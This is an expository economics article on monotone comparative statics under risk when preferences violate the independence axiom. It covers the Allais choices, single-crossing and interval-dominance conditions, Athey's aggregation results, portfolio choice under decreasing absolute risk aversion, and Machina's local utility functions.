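# Monotone comparative statics under risk without expected utility

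## Lotteries, preferences and the question of when choices rise

Monotone comparative statics studies when a change in circumstances can move a person's best choice in only one direction. For example, it examines whether a richer investor always buys more of a risky asset, or whether a saver always saves more when future income becomes less certain. Its results predict the direction of a change but not its size, so they need few assumptions about exact numbers. For choices under risk, economists derived most of these results by assuming that people maximise expected utility, which is the average of the values they attach to outcomes, weighted by probability. Since the 1950s, experiments have found people making choices that are inconsistent with this assumption. Raymond and Song (2026), in *Risk and Monotone Comparative Statics Without Independence*, give conditions under which the directional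 predictions hold even when people do not maximise expected utility.

A standard case is an investor with wealth w who puts x dollars into a risky asset and the remaining w − x into a safe one. Each dollar in the safe asset grows to r dollars. Each dollar in the risky asset grows to s dollars, where s is random. Final wealth is then

z = xs + (w − x)r = wr + x(s − r).

Let r be 1, and let s be 1.5 or 0.7 with equal probability. An investor with $100 who chooses x = 40 ends up with $120 or $88. If the investor has $150 instead, must the best x be higher?

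An investor who becomes richer may put more, the same or less into the risky asset. One who maximises the expected logarithm of final wealth puts two-thirds of wealth into it, so x rises from about 67 to 100. With the utility function −e^(−z/100), the best x is about 64 at both levels of wealth. With z − z²/500, it falls from about 88 to 59. All three investors are risk averse and prefer more money over the range in question. Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt studied this problem in the 1960s. Under expected utility, how x changes with wealth depends on whether a measure of risk aversion, −u₁₁/u₁, falls as wealth rises.

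### Expected utility and the Allais choices

Each choice of x gives the investor a lottery, a probability distribution over money outcomes. Economists usually write it as a cumulative distribution F, where F(z) is the probability of ending with z or less. For x = 40 in the example, F is 0 below $88, one-half from $88 up to $120, and 1 from $120 on. A preference functional V assigns each lottery a number, and preferred lotteries get higher numbers.

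Starmer (2000), in *Developments in Non-Expected Utility Theory*, sets out what has to be true for such a V to exist. The person must be able to rank any two lotteries, without ranking them in a circle. Preferences must also be continuous: if q is better than r and r is better than t, some mixture of q and t is exactly as good as r. These two axioms leave the shape of V almost entirely open. Expected utility needs one more, the independence axiom. If q is at least as good as r, then a lottery that yields q with probability p and t otherwise is at least as good as one that yields r with probability p and t otherwise, whatever t and p are. With all three axioms in place, V takes the form

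V(F) = ∫ u\*(z) dF(z),

and V is linear in probabilities: the value of a 30:70 mixture of F and G is 0.3V(F) + 0.7V(G).

The French economist Maurice Allais thought this a poor description of how people choose, and in 1953 he published two choice problems as a counterexample. In the first, a person picks A or B. In the second, the same person picks C or D. (Allais used francs; Starmer gives the problems in dollars.)

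| Lottery | Chance of $0 | Chance of $1 million | Chance of $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0 |
| D | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |

Allais expected many people to choose A over B, for the certainty of becoming a millionaire, and D over C, because the odds of winning look similar but D's prize is much larger. Many did. Nobody who maximises expected utility can strictly prefer both A to B and D to C. The first preference means that 0.11u\*(1) exceeds 0.10u\*(5) + 0.01u\*(0), with prizes in millions, and the second means the reverse. The two preferences also violate independence. In the table, A and B share a 0.89 chance of $1 million. Replacing that shared part with a 0.89 chance of nothing turns A into C and B into D, which under the axiom cannot change the ranking.

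Allais found a related pattern. Many people prefer $3,000 for sure to an 80% chance of $4,000, yet prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair is the first with both winning probabilities divided by four. Starmer stresses that the majority deviates in a predictable direction, whereas random error would produce scattered inconsistencies.

There is some dispute about how robust the pattern is. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, pooled 81 experiments from 29 studies and called the finding fragile. It tends to appear when the payoffs are large and hypothetical, when the middle prize is close to the top one, and when the experimenter presents each lottery as a plain list of probabilities. Gneezy, Halevy and colleagues (2024), in *How Real is Hypothetical?*, scaled up real incentives and found more deviation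 from expected utility. So the evidence against independence is better for large stakes than for laboratory choices in general. That is a reason to take it seriously for investment and saving, although real investors seldom see explicit probabilities.

Theorists have answered with a great many alternatives; Starmer's count was already well into double figures in 2000. Most of them keep a continuous V. They also keep a preference for first-order stochastic dominance, which F has over G when F gives at least as high a chance of exceeding every outcome level. What they relax is independence. Three families recur in work on comparative statics:

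- Rank-dependent utility is expected utility computed after a weighting function ω has transformed the cumulative probabilities, so that V(F) = ∫ u\*(z) dω(F(z)).
- Betweenness preferences, for which Dekel (1986), in *An Axiomatic Characterization of Preferences under Uncertainty*, gave an axiomatic foundation, keep only the part of independence under which any mixture of two equally good lotteries is as good as either.
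- Quadratic preferences add to one expected value half the square of another, V(F) = ∫ R(z) dF(z) + ½[∫ S(z) dF(z)]², for two functions of money R and S.

A simple weighting function is enough to produce Allais's pattern. Set u\* at 0, 1 and 2 for prizes of nothing, $1 million and $5 million, and let ω(p) = 2p − p². This ω is concave, so it overweights bad outcomes. In lottery B, the 0.01 chance of nothing gets a weight of 0.0199, the 0.10 chance of $5 million gets 1 − ω(0.90) = 0.01, and $1 million gets the remaining 0.9701. B is therefore worth 0.9701 + 0.02 = 0.9901, slightly less than A, which is worth 1. But D is worth 0.02, more than C, which is worth 0.0121. Without the weighting, B would be worth 1.09 and A would still be worth 1.

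### What it means for a best choice to rise

Let x be the action, θ the parameter, and U(x,θ) the value of the lottery they produce. In the portfolio problem, θ is wealth w, and U(x,w) is V evaluated at the distribution of wr + x(s − r). Let X\*(θ) be the set of actions that maximise U(x,θ). The problem is to find conditions under which X\*(θ) rises with θ.

The older method is the implicit function theorem. Sarver (2023), in *Microeconomic Theory Lecture Notes*, lists what it takes: a solution exists, U is twice continuously differentiable, U is strictly concave in x, and the solution lies in the interior of the feasible range. The best action x\*(θ) then solves U1 = 0, and differentiating that equation gives

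x\*′(θ) = −U12/U11.

Since U11 is negative, the sign of U12 determines the direction in which the choice moves. But most of the assumptions don't affect the answer. Sarver's example is a monopolist whose costs fall. Whether output rises depends only on what happens to marginal cost, but applying the theorem also requires restricting the demand curve, only to make profit concave.

Portfolios raise the same difficulty, because an investor may hold none of the risky asset, which is a corner solution. A worse problem arises outside expected utility, where, as Dekel points out, risk aversion alone does not make the demand for an asset continuous. A small increase in wealth may make the best x jump, and the derivative whose sign we would check does not exist at that point.

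The modern method compares actions directly and needs no derivatives. Because there may be several best actions, it needs a way to compare sets. The usual choice is the strong set order, in which set B is higher than set A if, whenever some a in A is at least as large as some b in B, both numbers belong to both sets. For example, {2, 3, 4} is higher than {1, 2, 3}. But {2, 4} is not higher than {1, 3}, even though its smallest and largest members are both larger, because 3 in {1, 3} exceeds 2 in {2, 4} and 2 does not belong to {1, 3}. When each set holds a single number, the strong set order is the ordinary order on numbers.

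If the set of best actions changes from {1, 3} to {2, 4} as the parameter rises, a person could move down from 3 to 2. The strong set order rules out this change.

The conditions on U all concern the gain from a higher action and how it changes with θ. U is supermodular if the gain grows with θ: for any x̂ > x and θ̂ > θ,

U(x̂,θ̂) − U(x,θ̂) ≥ U(x̂,θ) − U(x,θ).

U is log-supermodular if it is nonnegative and the proportional gain from raising x to x̂ grows with θ, so that U(x̂,θ̂)U(x,θ) ≥ U(x̂,θ)U(x,θ̂). This version matters under risk because integrating over states preserves it.

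Single crossing is weaker than either. A function g of one variable is single crossing if, once it reaches zero, it never goes negative, and once it is positive, it stays positive. The sequence −3, 0, 2, 1 is single crossing even though it falls at the end, but −3, 2, 0 is not, because it returns to zero after being positive. An objective U has single crossing in two variables if, for every pair x̂ > x, the gain U(x̂,θ) − U(x,θ) is single crossing in θ. The table shows payoffs from two actions, x = 1 and x = 2, at a low and a high θ.

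| Payoffs at low θ | Payoffs at high θ | Gain from x = 2 | Ratio of payoffs | Supermodular | Log-supermodular | Single crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 10, 15 | 1, then 5 | 2, then 1.5 | yes | no | yes |
| 10, 12 | 2, 3 | 2, then 1 | 1.2, then 1.5 | no | yes | yes |
| 1, 4 | 4, 5 | 3, then 1 | 4, then 1.25 | no | no | yes |
| 1, 2 | 5, 4 | 1, then −1 | 2, then 0.8 | no | no | no |

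### Why single crossing is enough

Shannon and Milgrom (1994), in *Monotone Comparative Statics*, found a necessary and sufficient condition for the set of solutions to rise. For a single action, the condition is that U has single crossing in two variables, and X\*(θ) then rises in the strong set order.

To prove the result, let θ̂ be higher than θ, let a be a best action at θ and b a best action at θ̂, and suppose that a > b. Since a is best at θ, it does at least as well as b there. By single crossing, it also does at least as well as b at θ̂, where b is best, so a is best at θ̂ too. Now suppose that b were not best at θ. Then a would be strictly better than b at θ and, by single crossing, strictly better at θ̂, which contradicts b being best there. Both actions are therefore best at both parameter values, as the strong set order requires. The argument does not need smoothness, a single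 peak or an interior solution. Sarver also shows that the feasible set may rise with the parameter, which covers an investor who cannot borrow and must keep x between 0 and w.

U must have single crossing if the best action is to rise on every menu of actions, including every menu of two. It must also be supermodular if the result is to hold after subtracting a cost px, for any price p. In the third row of the table, for example, at a price of 2 per unit, the gain from the higher action falls from 3 − 2 = 1 to 1 − 2 = −1, so the best action falls.

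With several actions, the theorem also requires quasisupermodularity, which means that if raising one action is beneficial when the others are low, it is still beneficial when they are high. Amir and Rietzke (2025), in *A Comment on “Monotone Comparative Statics”*, show that when one compares only two problems, it is enough for some third problem lying between them to have this property. The property holds automatically when there is only one action, as in the portfolio problem.

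### When single crossing fails and choices still rise

Few people face every possible menu. An investor typically chooses from an interval of amounts, and for intervals a condition weaker than single crossing is enough to ensure that choices rise with the parameter. Quah and Strulovici (2009) introduced this condition, the interval dominance order, in *Comparative Statics, Informativeness, and the Interval Dominance Order*. It applies the single-crossing test only to pairs x̂ > x in which x̂, at the lower parameter, does at least as well as every action between x and x̂.

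One of their examples is a firm that must choose the capacity x of a plant before it knows demand. The good sells at a price of 1. Let each unit of capacity cost 0.2. If demand is 10 and each unit costs 0.1 to make, profit rises by 0.7 per unit of capacity up to x = 10 and falls by 0.2 per unit after that. If demand is 12 but each unit costs 0.7 to make, profit rises by only 0.1 per unit up to x = 12 and then falls by 0.2. The best capacity therefore rises from 10 to 12. But single crossing fails, because a capacity of 16 earns more than a capacity of 8 at the lower demand (5.8 against 5.6) and less at the higher demand (0.4 against 0.8). Interval dominance still holds, because it tests a pair only when the larger capacity does at least as well at the lower demand as every capacity between the two, and 16 does worse than 10.

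Quah and Strulovici prove that under interval dominance the set of best actions rises on every interval of feasible actions, and that the converse holds under a mild regularity condition. The proof is nearly the same as the one above. If a is best at θ on an interval that also contains b < a, then a does at least as well as everything between them, so the test applies to the pair and the rest of the argument still holds.

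The condition also works for objectives with more than one peak. For example, an owner must decide when to stop a project that yields 10 in its first year, −20 in its second and 25 in its third. Stopping after one year and stopping after three are both local peaks. Continuing from the first year to the third adds −20d + 25d², where d is the value today of a dollar a year from now. This is positive only if d exceeds 0.8, so a patient owner stops later. Quah and Strulovici prove the general result for any stream of gains and losses in continuous time. Lowering the discount rate multiplies the slope of the objective by a positive factor that increases with x, and they show that any such factor is enough for interval dominance.

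Raymond and Song rely on a special case. If U is differentiable and quasiconcave in the action, meaning that it has a single peak or plateau, and its slope U1(x,θ) is single crossing in θ at each x, then interval dominance holds. For any pair x < x̂ that qualifies for the test, the single peak implies that U never falls between x and x̂ at the lower θ. Its slope there is therefore nonnegative and stays nonnegative at the higher θ, so x̂ still does at least as well as x. This reduces the problem to the sign of one derivative, but it requires a single peak. Risk aversion guarantees that peak in the portfolio problem under expected utility, but without independence it must be assumed separately.

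### Where the action and the parameter enter

To turn conditions on U into conditions on preferences and odds, we need to know how x and θ affect the lottery. Raymond and Song distinguish three channels. A variable can change the odds of the states, the money paid in each state, or the preferences themselves. For an investor, better prospects for the risky asset change the odds, an inheritance changes the money paid, and growing more cautious with age changes preferences over the same lotteries.

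Raymond and Song's analysis lets x and θ each affect either the odds of the state or the money paid in each state, but they cannot both affect the same one. The portfolio problem fits this rule if the state is y = x(s − r), the gain or loss on the risky position. If the state is the return s instead, wealth and the amount invested both change the money paid. With y as the state, the amount invested changes only the odds of y, and wealth changes only the money paid, wr + y. In the earlier example, moving x from 40 to 80 turns an even chance of +20 or −12 into an even chance of +40 or −24. Raymond and Song regard the rule as a way of writing problems down rather than a real limit on which problems the method covers.

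Under expected utility, odds and utilities enter the objective as a product inside an integral, so a result for actions that change the odds and parameters that change the payoffs usually also holds when actions change the payoffs and parameters change the odds. Without independence, this symmetry generally fails, because the local utility function that replaces u\* depends on the lottery the person holds, which changes whenever the odds or the payoffs change.

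## The expected-utility results

Under expected utility, a single integral gives the gain from a higher action. Suppose the action x sets the odds of the states through a density h(s;x), and the parameter θ enters the utility u\*(s,θ) of each state. Raising the action from x to x̂ then adds

U(x̂,θ) − U(x,θ) = ∫ u\*(s,θ)[h(s;x̂) − h(s;x)] ds.

The actions appear only in the bracket and the parameter only in the utility. The best action rises with θ if this gain is single crossing in θ. But an integral is a kind of sum, and sums of single-crossing functions need not be single crossing. For example, a gain of 3 at low θ and 1 at high θ is single crossing, and so is a gain of −2 at both, but their sum is 1 at low θ and −1 at high θ, which is not single crossing.

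### The aggregation lemma

Integrating against a log-supermodular weight preserves single crossing. If l(s) is single crossing and k(s,θ) is positive and log-supermodular, then K(θ) = ∫ l(s)k(s,θ) ds is single crossing in θ.

Orrillo (2026), in *Strictly Speaking*, credits the result to the mathematician Samuel Karlin, writing in 1968, and to the economist Susan Athey. His proof compares the weights at two parameter values. Take θ̂ > θ, let s0 be the state at which l changes sign, and let R(s) = k(s,θ̂)/k(s,θ). Because k is log-supermodular, R never falls as s rises. Now write

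K(θ̂) = ∫ l(s)R(s)k(s,θ) ds = ∫ l(s)[R(s) − R(s0)]k(s,θ) ds + R(s0)K(θ).

Both l(s) and R(s) − R(s0) are nonpositive below s0 and nonnegative above it, so their product is never negative and K(θ̂) ≥ R(s0)K(θ). Since R(s0) is positive, K(θ̂) is nonnegative whenever K(θ) is nonnegative, and positive whenever K(θ) is positive. If l never changes sign, the result is immediate.

For example, let l be −3, 1 and 2 in three states. With equal weights of 1, the weighted sum of l is 0. If the weights change to 1, 2 and 4, their ratio to the original weights rises across the states, and the sum becomes 7. With weights of 3, 1 and 1, the ratio falls and the sum is −6.

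Neither assumption can be dropped unless the other changes. If R falls anywhere, Orrillo's construction gives a counterexample. It sets l to −1 on a short interval where R is high and to a positive constant on a later interval where R is lower, with the constant chosen so that K(θ) = 0. Then K(θ̂) is negative. For the other assumption, suppose that l is continuous, positive at s1 and negative at some higher s2. Let k be a narrow bell curve around s1 at θ and a bell curve of the same width around s2 at θ̂. These weights are log-supermodular, but K is positive at θ and negative at θ̂.

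The lemma concerns the sign of K, not its slope. In Orrillo's example, k(s,θ) = e^(sθ³), with l = −1 for s up to 1 and l = 1 for s between 1 and 2. Near θ = 0, K is approximately θ³, so it changes from negative to positive at a point where its slope is zero. An implicit-function argument would fail there, but a comparison of actions needs only the sign. Orrillo finds that DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, in an influential 2005 paper on auctions, inferred a positive slope from a condition that guarantees only the change of sign. Their ranking of revenues still holds after the correction.

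### Three ways to split the gain

Athey (1998), in *Comparative Statics Under Uncertainty*, built a general theory of choice under risk on single crossing and log-supermodularity, and published the final version in 2002. Her Proposition 2 there contains three pairs of conditions. They correspond to three ways of writing the gain, which integration by parts connects:

U(x̂,θ) − U(x,θ)
= ∫ u\*(s,θ)[h(s;x̂) − h(s;x)] ds
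= ∫ u\*1(s,θ)[H(s;x) − H(s;x̂)] ds
= ∫ [−u\*11(s,θ)] D(s) ds,

where D(s) is the integral of H(t;x) − H(t;x̂) over all t up to s. The last line requires both actions to give s the same mean. In each line, one factor depends on the actions and the other on the parameter, so the lemma applies if the action factor is single crossing in s and the utility factor is log-supermodular.

| Pair | Condition on the odds, for every x̂ > x | Condition on utility |
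|---|---|---|
| Utility | h(s;x̂) − h(s;x) is single crossing in s | u\* is nonnegative and log-supermodular in (s,θ) |
| Marginal utility | H(s;x) − H(s;x̂) is single crossing in s | u\*1 is nonnegative and log-supermodular in (s,θ) |
| Curvature | D(s) is single crossing in s, and the means are equal | −u\*11 is nonnegative and log-supermodular in (s,θ) |

In the utility pair, a higher action makes low states less likely and high states more likely. Anyone whose utility always rises with the state would take the highest action, so the pair is informative only when utility does not always rise. Suppose a grower can irrigate, which moves 0.2 of probability from dry soil to wet soil. Irrigation is worth −0.2 for a crop that earns 4 on dry soil and 3 on wet soil, and 0.2 for a thirstier crop that earns 1 and 2. The ratio of wet to dry earnings has risen from 0.75 to 2, as log-supermodularity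 requires. Raymond and Song point out that adding a constant to u\* changes no choice under expected utility but can destroy log-supermodularity.

The marginal-utility pair is the one that matters for investors. Its condition on the odds lets a higher action make both very bad and very good outcomes more likely, and the mean may rise too. Its condition on utility is equivalent to −u\*11/u\*1 falling as θ rises, so a higher θ means a more risk-tolerant person. Pratt's theorem, which Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer (2025), in *Comparative risk attitude and the aggregation of single-crossing*, restate for outcomes of any kind, translates this into behaviour. Whenever the more risk-tolerant person prefers a sure outcome to a lottery, the other person does too. (Curello and colleagues also show that ranking people this way amounts to single crossing of their utility differences plus a condition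 called signed-ratio monotonicity.)

Under this pair, more risk-tolerant people choose the more spread-out lotteries. The result goes back to Diamond and Stiglitz's *Increases in risk and in risk aversion*, a 1973 working paper published in 1974. Athey presented the other two pairs as new. Ian Jewitt's *Choosing Between Risky Prospects* (1989) starts from the lotteries and characterises the families that can be ordered so that more risk-tolerant people always choose higher in the order.

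The curvature pair covers changes that keep the mean fixed. Let lottery A pay $1,000 with probability 3/4 and $3,000 with probability 1/4, and let B pay nothing with probability 1/4 and $2,000 with probability 3/4. Both have a mean of $1,500 and the same variance, but B has the worse downside. If B is the higher action, D(s) is first negative and then positive. A person with quadratic utility, whose u\*11 is constant, is indifferent between the lotteries, while a person whose −u\*11 falls as money increases prefers A. As θ rises and −u\*11 shifts towards high outcomes, a person may switch from A to B but never back.

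Each row of the table has a weaker condition on the odds and a stronger condition on utility than the row above it. A change in the odds that passes the utility pair's test produces first-order stochastic dominance, so H(s;x) − H(s;x̂) is never negative and the change also passes the marginal-utility test. For utility, the implication runs in the opposite direction, because if u\*1 is log-supermodular, so is its integral, which is u\* measured from the worst state. The same reasoning applies to the marginal-utility and curvature pairs when the change preserves the mean.

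Athey's theory also covers parameters that change the probabilities. Kartik, Lee and Rappoport (2019), in *Single-Crossing Differences on Distributions*, describe an agent who receives a signal θ about an unknown state. Here the payoff gain from a higher action replaces l, and the density of the state given the signal replaces k.

### The sense in which the conditions are necessary

Athey describes her conditions as necessary and sufficient, while Raymond and Song describe them as sufficient but not necessary. Both descriptions are right because they use "necessary" in different senses.

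Athey fixes one condition and asks what the other must be for the gain to be single crossing in every case the fixed condition allows. If u\*1 is not log-supermodular, some family of lotteries for which H(s;x) − H(s;x̂) is single crossing will make the gain positive at some θ and negative at a higher θ̂. Likewise, if a family of lotteries fails the single-crossing test, the gain will fail to be single crossing for some people whose u\*1 is log-supermodular. The two counterexamples to the lemma above show how to build such cases. Athey calls the result "minimal sufficient conditions" on a pair of functions, meaning that relaxing the condition on one requires tightening the condition on the other.

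Raymond and Song consider one person choosing from one family of lotteries. That person's best action may well rise with θ even when both conditions fail, since the integral needs to have the right sign only for those particular functions.

Kartik and colleagues study the extreme case, in which the lotteries are unrestricted. They ask when the difference in expected utility between any two lotteries changes sign at most once, in either direction, as θ rises. If there is a lowest and a highest type, every type's preferences must be represented by a weighted average of those two types' utility functions, with more weight on the highest type's as θ rises. This excludes most familiar families of utility functions. For example, if voters' losses are a power of the distance between the outcome and their ideal point, only squared loss satisfies the condition. To allow more kinds of utility, an economist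 has to know something about the lotteries on offer, as we do in the portfolio problem.

### Why a richer investor takes more risk

In *Risk aversion in the small and in the large* (1964), Pratt related the ratio −u\*11/u\*1 to the premium a person would pay to avoid a risk. For a small fair bet, the premium is about half the variance times this ratio. With log utility, the ratio at wealth z is 1/z, so a person with $100 would pay about 50 cents to avoid a coin flip to win or lose $10, and a person with $200 would pay about 25 cents. Decreasing absolute risk aversion means the ratio falls as wealth rises.

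To apply the lemma to the investor, let the state again be the gain or loss y = x(s − r), with final wealth wr + y. If Fs is the distribution of the return s, then y has the distribution H(y;x) = Fs(r + y/x). For x̂ > x,

H(y;x) − H(y;x̂) = Fs(r + y/x) − Fs(r + y/x̂).

The difference is at most zero when y is negative, because y/x is then below y/x̂, and at least zero when y is positive. A larger position therefore satisfies the marginal-utility pair's condition on the odds for any distribution of returns, with the crossing at y = 0.

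The gain from the larger position is

U(x̂,w) − U(x,w) = ∫ u\*1(wr + y)[H(y;x) − H(y;x̂)] dy.

By the lemma, this is single crossing in wealth if u\*1(wr + y) is log-supermodular in (y,w), meaning that for ŵ > w, the ratio u\*1(ŵr + y)/u\*1(wr + y) rises with y. The derivative of the ratio's logarithm is the value of −u\*11/u\*1 at wr + y minus its value at ŵr + y. This is nonnegative exactly when absolute risk aversion is no higher at the greater wealth. So under decreasing absolute risk aversion, the best investment rises with wealth. Because the lemma gives single crossing directly, the derivation does not assume that the investor is risk averse or that U has a single peak in x.

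The asset in the earlier portfolio example pays 1.5 or 0.7 per dollar. For an investor with log utility, raising x from 40 to 80 changes expected utility by about −0.006 with $80 of wealth, 0.004 with $100 and 0.010 with $150, so the gain changes sign once as wealth rises, from negative to positive.

A different asset gives simple formulas. Let r = 1, and let s be 0.5 or 2 with equal chance. With log utility, the investor maximises ½ln(w + x) + ½ln(w − x/2). The first-order condition is 1/(w + x) = ½/(w − x/2), which gives x = w/2. With constant absolute risk aversion a, utility is −e^(−az) and the condition becomes e^(−ax) = ½e^(ax/2), which gives

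x = ln 2/(1.5a).

Wealth drops out because it multiplies the utility of every outcome by the same factor, e^(−aw). The table adds an investor with quadratic utility, whose absolute risk aversion rises with wealth. The two middle columns give the ratio from the lemma, u\*1(150 + y)/u\*1(100 + y), after a loss of 25 and a gain of 50.

| Utility | −u\*11/u\*1 | Ratio at y = −25 | Ratio at y = 50 | Best x at w = 100 | Best x at w = 150 |
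|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ln z | 1/z | 0.60 | 0.75 | 50 | 75 |
| −e^(−z/100) | 1/100 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 46.2 | 46.2 |
| z − z²/500 | 1/(250 − z) | 0.71 | 0.50 | 60 | 40 |

Assets with two possible returns also show in what sense decreasing absolute risk aversion is necessary. For a risk-averse investor who holds some of such an asset, the best x balances marginal utility at the good and bad outcomes. A little more wealth lowers both, and the best x rises if marginal utility falls proportionally faster at the bad outcome, which means that −u\*11/u\*1 is higher there. Risk aversion at other levels of wealth doesn't matter, so decreasing absolute risk aversion is not necessary for this investor and this asset. But if −u\*11/u\*1 is higher at some level of wealth than at a lower one, we can choose initial wealth between the two levels and design an asset that leads to these two outcomes. The investor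 then buys less of it after becoming slightly richer. Therefore, no condition on utility weaker than decreasing absolute risk aversion guarantees the result for every asset.

Investors usually bear other risks too, such as an uncertain salary. Jewitt (1987), in *Risk Aversion and the Choice Between Risky Prospects*, notes that comparisons based on risk aversion do not generally carry over when there is a second source of uncertainty, and develops conditions under which they do. The wealth result carries over if the salary is independent of the asset's return, because decreasing absolute risk aversion means that the logarithm of marginal utility is convex, and averaging over salaries preserves this convexity.

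### One utility function for every lottery

These derivations all use the same u\* for both actions and at both levels of wealth. Because V is linear in probabilities, the difference between two lotteries is the integral of one fixed function, and higher wealth only moves the investor along that function. So a condition on the curvature of u\* is enough to determine how the ratio in the lemma behaves.

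With quadratic preferences, which combine the expected values of two functions R and S, this is no longer true. The difference between two lotteries F̂ and F is

V(F̂) − V(F) = ∫ [R(z) + mS(z)] d(F̂ − F)(z),

where m is the average of the expected values of S under F̂ and F. The function R + mS plays the part of u\*, but m depends on both actions and on wealth. Absolute risk aversion may fall with z for R + mS at every fixed m. Yet the ratio in the lemma now has one value of m in the numerator and another in the denominator, and it can fall as y rises.

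## Local utility functions and the smoothness they need

With quadratic preferences, the function that replaces u\* depends on which lotteries the person is comparing. Machina (1982), in *Expected Utility Analysis without the Independence Axiom*, handled the general case by giving each lottery F its own utility function, u(z,F). The expected value of this local utility function ranks small changes away from F, though not necessarily large ones. In place of the independence axiom, Machina assumed only that preferences are smooth, meaning roughly that V has no jumps or kinks as the probabilities change.

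### Expected utility near one lottery

A smooth curve is nearly straight close to any of its points. In the same way, a smooth V is nearly linear in the probabilities close to any lottery F, and a functional that is linear in the probabilities is an expected utility. For a lottery G near F,

V(G) − V(F) = ∫ u(z,F) d(G − F)(z) + remainder,

where the remainder shrinks faster than the distance between F and G.

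We can find u(z,F) by mixing F with a small probability t of getting z. As t rises from zero, V changes at the rate u(z,F) − ∫ u(y,F) dF(y). Doing this for every z gives the whole function up to an additive constant. *Affine Gateaux Differentials and the von Mises Statistical Calculus* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2024) shows that the constant has no meaning, because probabilities sum to one and raising one requires lowering another. *Local utility functions* (Bardsley, 1993) gives an explicit formula that yields u(z,F) for several common decision rules.

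Take the rank-dependent person who made Allais's choices, with ω(p) = 2p − p² and utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for nothing, $1 million and $5 million. If p now stands for the chance of nothing and q for the chance of $5 million, the value of a lottery simplifies to

V = (1 − p)² + q².

Moving a little probability from $1 million to $0 changes V at the rate −2(1 − p), and moving it to $5 million instead changes V at the rate 2q. If we set the local utility of $1 million to zero, these rates are the local utilities of $0 and $5 million.

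| Lottery held | Local utility of $0 | Local utility of $1 million | Local utility of $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: $1 million for sure | −2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| B: 0.01 chance of $0, 0.10 of $5 million | −1.98 | 0 | 0.20 |
| C: 0.89 chance of $0, 0.11 of $1 million | −0.22 | 0 | 0 |
| D: 0.90 chance of $0, 0.10 of $5 million | −0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |

A slightly higher chance of getting nothing is very bad for someone who holds A and hardly matters to someone who holds C. An expected-utility maximiser would have the same numbers in every row.

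### From small changes to large ones

Going from A to B changes the probabilities in the same way as going from C to D. In each case, a probability of 0.11 moves from $1 million to other outcomes, with 0.01 going to $0 and 0.10 to $5 million. By the local utilities at C, the change from C to D is worth 0.01 × (−0.22) + 0.10 × 0 = −0.0022. Yet the person prefers D. The approximation has the wrong sign because D is not close enough to C.

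Machina (1985), in *Generalized Expected Utility Analysis and the Nature of Observed Violations*, explains how to get exact answers for large changes. Let Fα = (1 − α)F + αG be the mixture a fraction α of the way from F to G. Adding up the small changes along the path gives

V(G) − V(F) = ∫₀¹ [∫ u(z,Fα) d(G − F)(z)] dα,

with no remainder. On the way from C to D, the inner integral rises steadily from −0.0022 to 0.018. Its average is 0.0079, which is exactly V(D) − V(C). From A to B it rises from −0.02 to 0.0002 and averages −0.0099, so the person keeps A.

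The formula turns statements about local utility functions into statements about preferences between any two lotteries. Integrating the inner part by parts gives

∫ u(z,Fα) d(G − F)(z) = ∫ u1(z,Fα)[F(z) − G(z)] dz.

If G first-order dominates F, the bracket is never negative. So if every local utility function increases in z, the inner integral is nonnegative all along the path, and the person likes G at least as much as F. Conversely, suppose some lottery F can pay $50, and the local utility function at F gives $60 a lower utility than $50. Moving a small enough probability from $50 to $60 then makes the person worse off, although the new lottery first-order dominates F.

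For risk aversion the relevant change is a mean-preserving spread, which moves probability outwards and leaves the mean alone. Take 0.02 of probability from $50 and put 0.01 on $40 and 0.01 on $60. To first order, this changes V by

0.01 × [u(40,F) − 2u(50,F) + u(60,F)],

which is at most zero if u(z,F) is concave in z. When all the local utility functions are concave, the inner integral is never positive for any spread, however large, so the person dislikes every one. As Machina notes, the converse holds too. A rank-dependent person whose u\* and ω are both concave passes this test.

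The Arrow–Pratt comparison carries over in the same form. One person is more risk averse than another if −u11(z,F)/u1(z,F) is higher for the first at every z and every F. The ratio does not depend on which V represents the preferences, because replacing V by an increasing function of V multiplies u(z,F) by a positive number that is the same for every z and so cancels in the ratio.

### Three kinds of smoothness

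How smooth V must be depends on the kind of path along which the lottery changes. Below, o(t) stands for a term that becomes negligible relative to t as t approaches zero.

- V is Gateaux differentiable at F if, for every lottery G, V((1 − t)F + tG) − V(F) = t ∫ u(z,F) d(G − F)(z) + o(t).
- V is Hadamard differentiable at F if the approximation also works along curves: whenever lotteries Ht change smoothly with t and H0 = F, the change V(Ht) − V(F) equals t ∫ u(z,F) dK(z) + o(t). Here K(z) is the rate at which Ht(z) changes at t = 0.
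- V is Fréchet differentiable at F if, for every lottery G, V(G) − V(F) = ∫ u(z,F) d(G − F)(z) + o(‖G − F‖), where ‖G − F‖ = ∫ |G(z) − F(z)| dz is the area between the two cumulative distributions.

Fréchet differentiability implies Hadamard, which implies Gateaux, and where more than one holds, the local utility function is the same.

Gateaux differentiability concerns only straight paths, which are mixtures of F with another lottery. That is enough for the exact formula above, and so for the results on dominance and risk aversion. It requires a rate of change in every direction, and all these rates must come from one function u(z,F). The rates can exist without such a function, as an example from Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues shows when restated for lotteries. Suppose that V includes the term √(pq), where p and q are the chances of the worst and best of three outcomes, and that the person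 starts with the middle outcome for sure. Moving probability t entirely to the worst outcome, or entirely to the best, leaves the term at zero. Splitting t equally between them raises the term to t/2. No single function can produce rates of zero, zero and one-half, because the third would have to be the average of the first two.

As an investor changes x, the lottery she holds moves along a curve rather than a straight line. In the example with a risky asset that pays 1.5 or 0.7 per dollar, going from x = 40 to x = 50 turns an even chance of $120 or $88 into an even chance of $125 or $85. A straight line between the two would pass through lotteries with four outcomes, which no choice of x produces. The first-order condition for x therefore requires differentiating V along the curve, which takes a chain rule. Raymond and Song point out that Hadamard differentiability is the weakest standard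 notion of differentiability that has one. Chew, Epstein and Zilcha (1986), in *A Correspondence Theorem Between Expected Utility and Smooth Utility*, prove that a Gateaux differentiable V is also Hadamard differentiable if its local utility functions are continuous and stay within a common bound.

In their definition, a path is smooth only if the cumulative probability at every outcome level changes smoothly with x. A return with a density meets this condition, but a coin flip does not, because its cumulative distribution jumps at two points that move as x changes.

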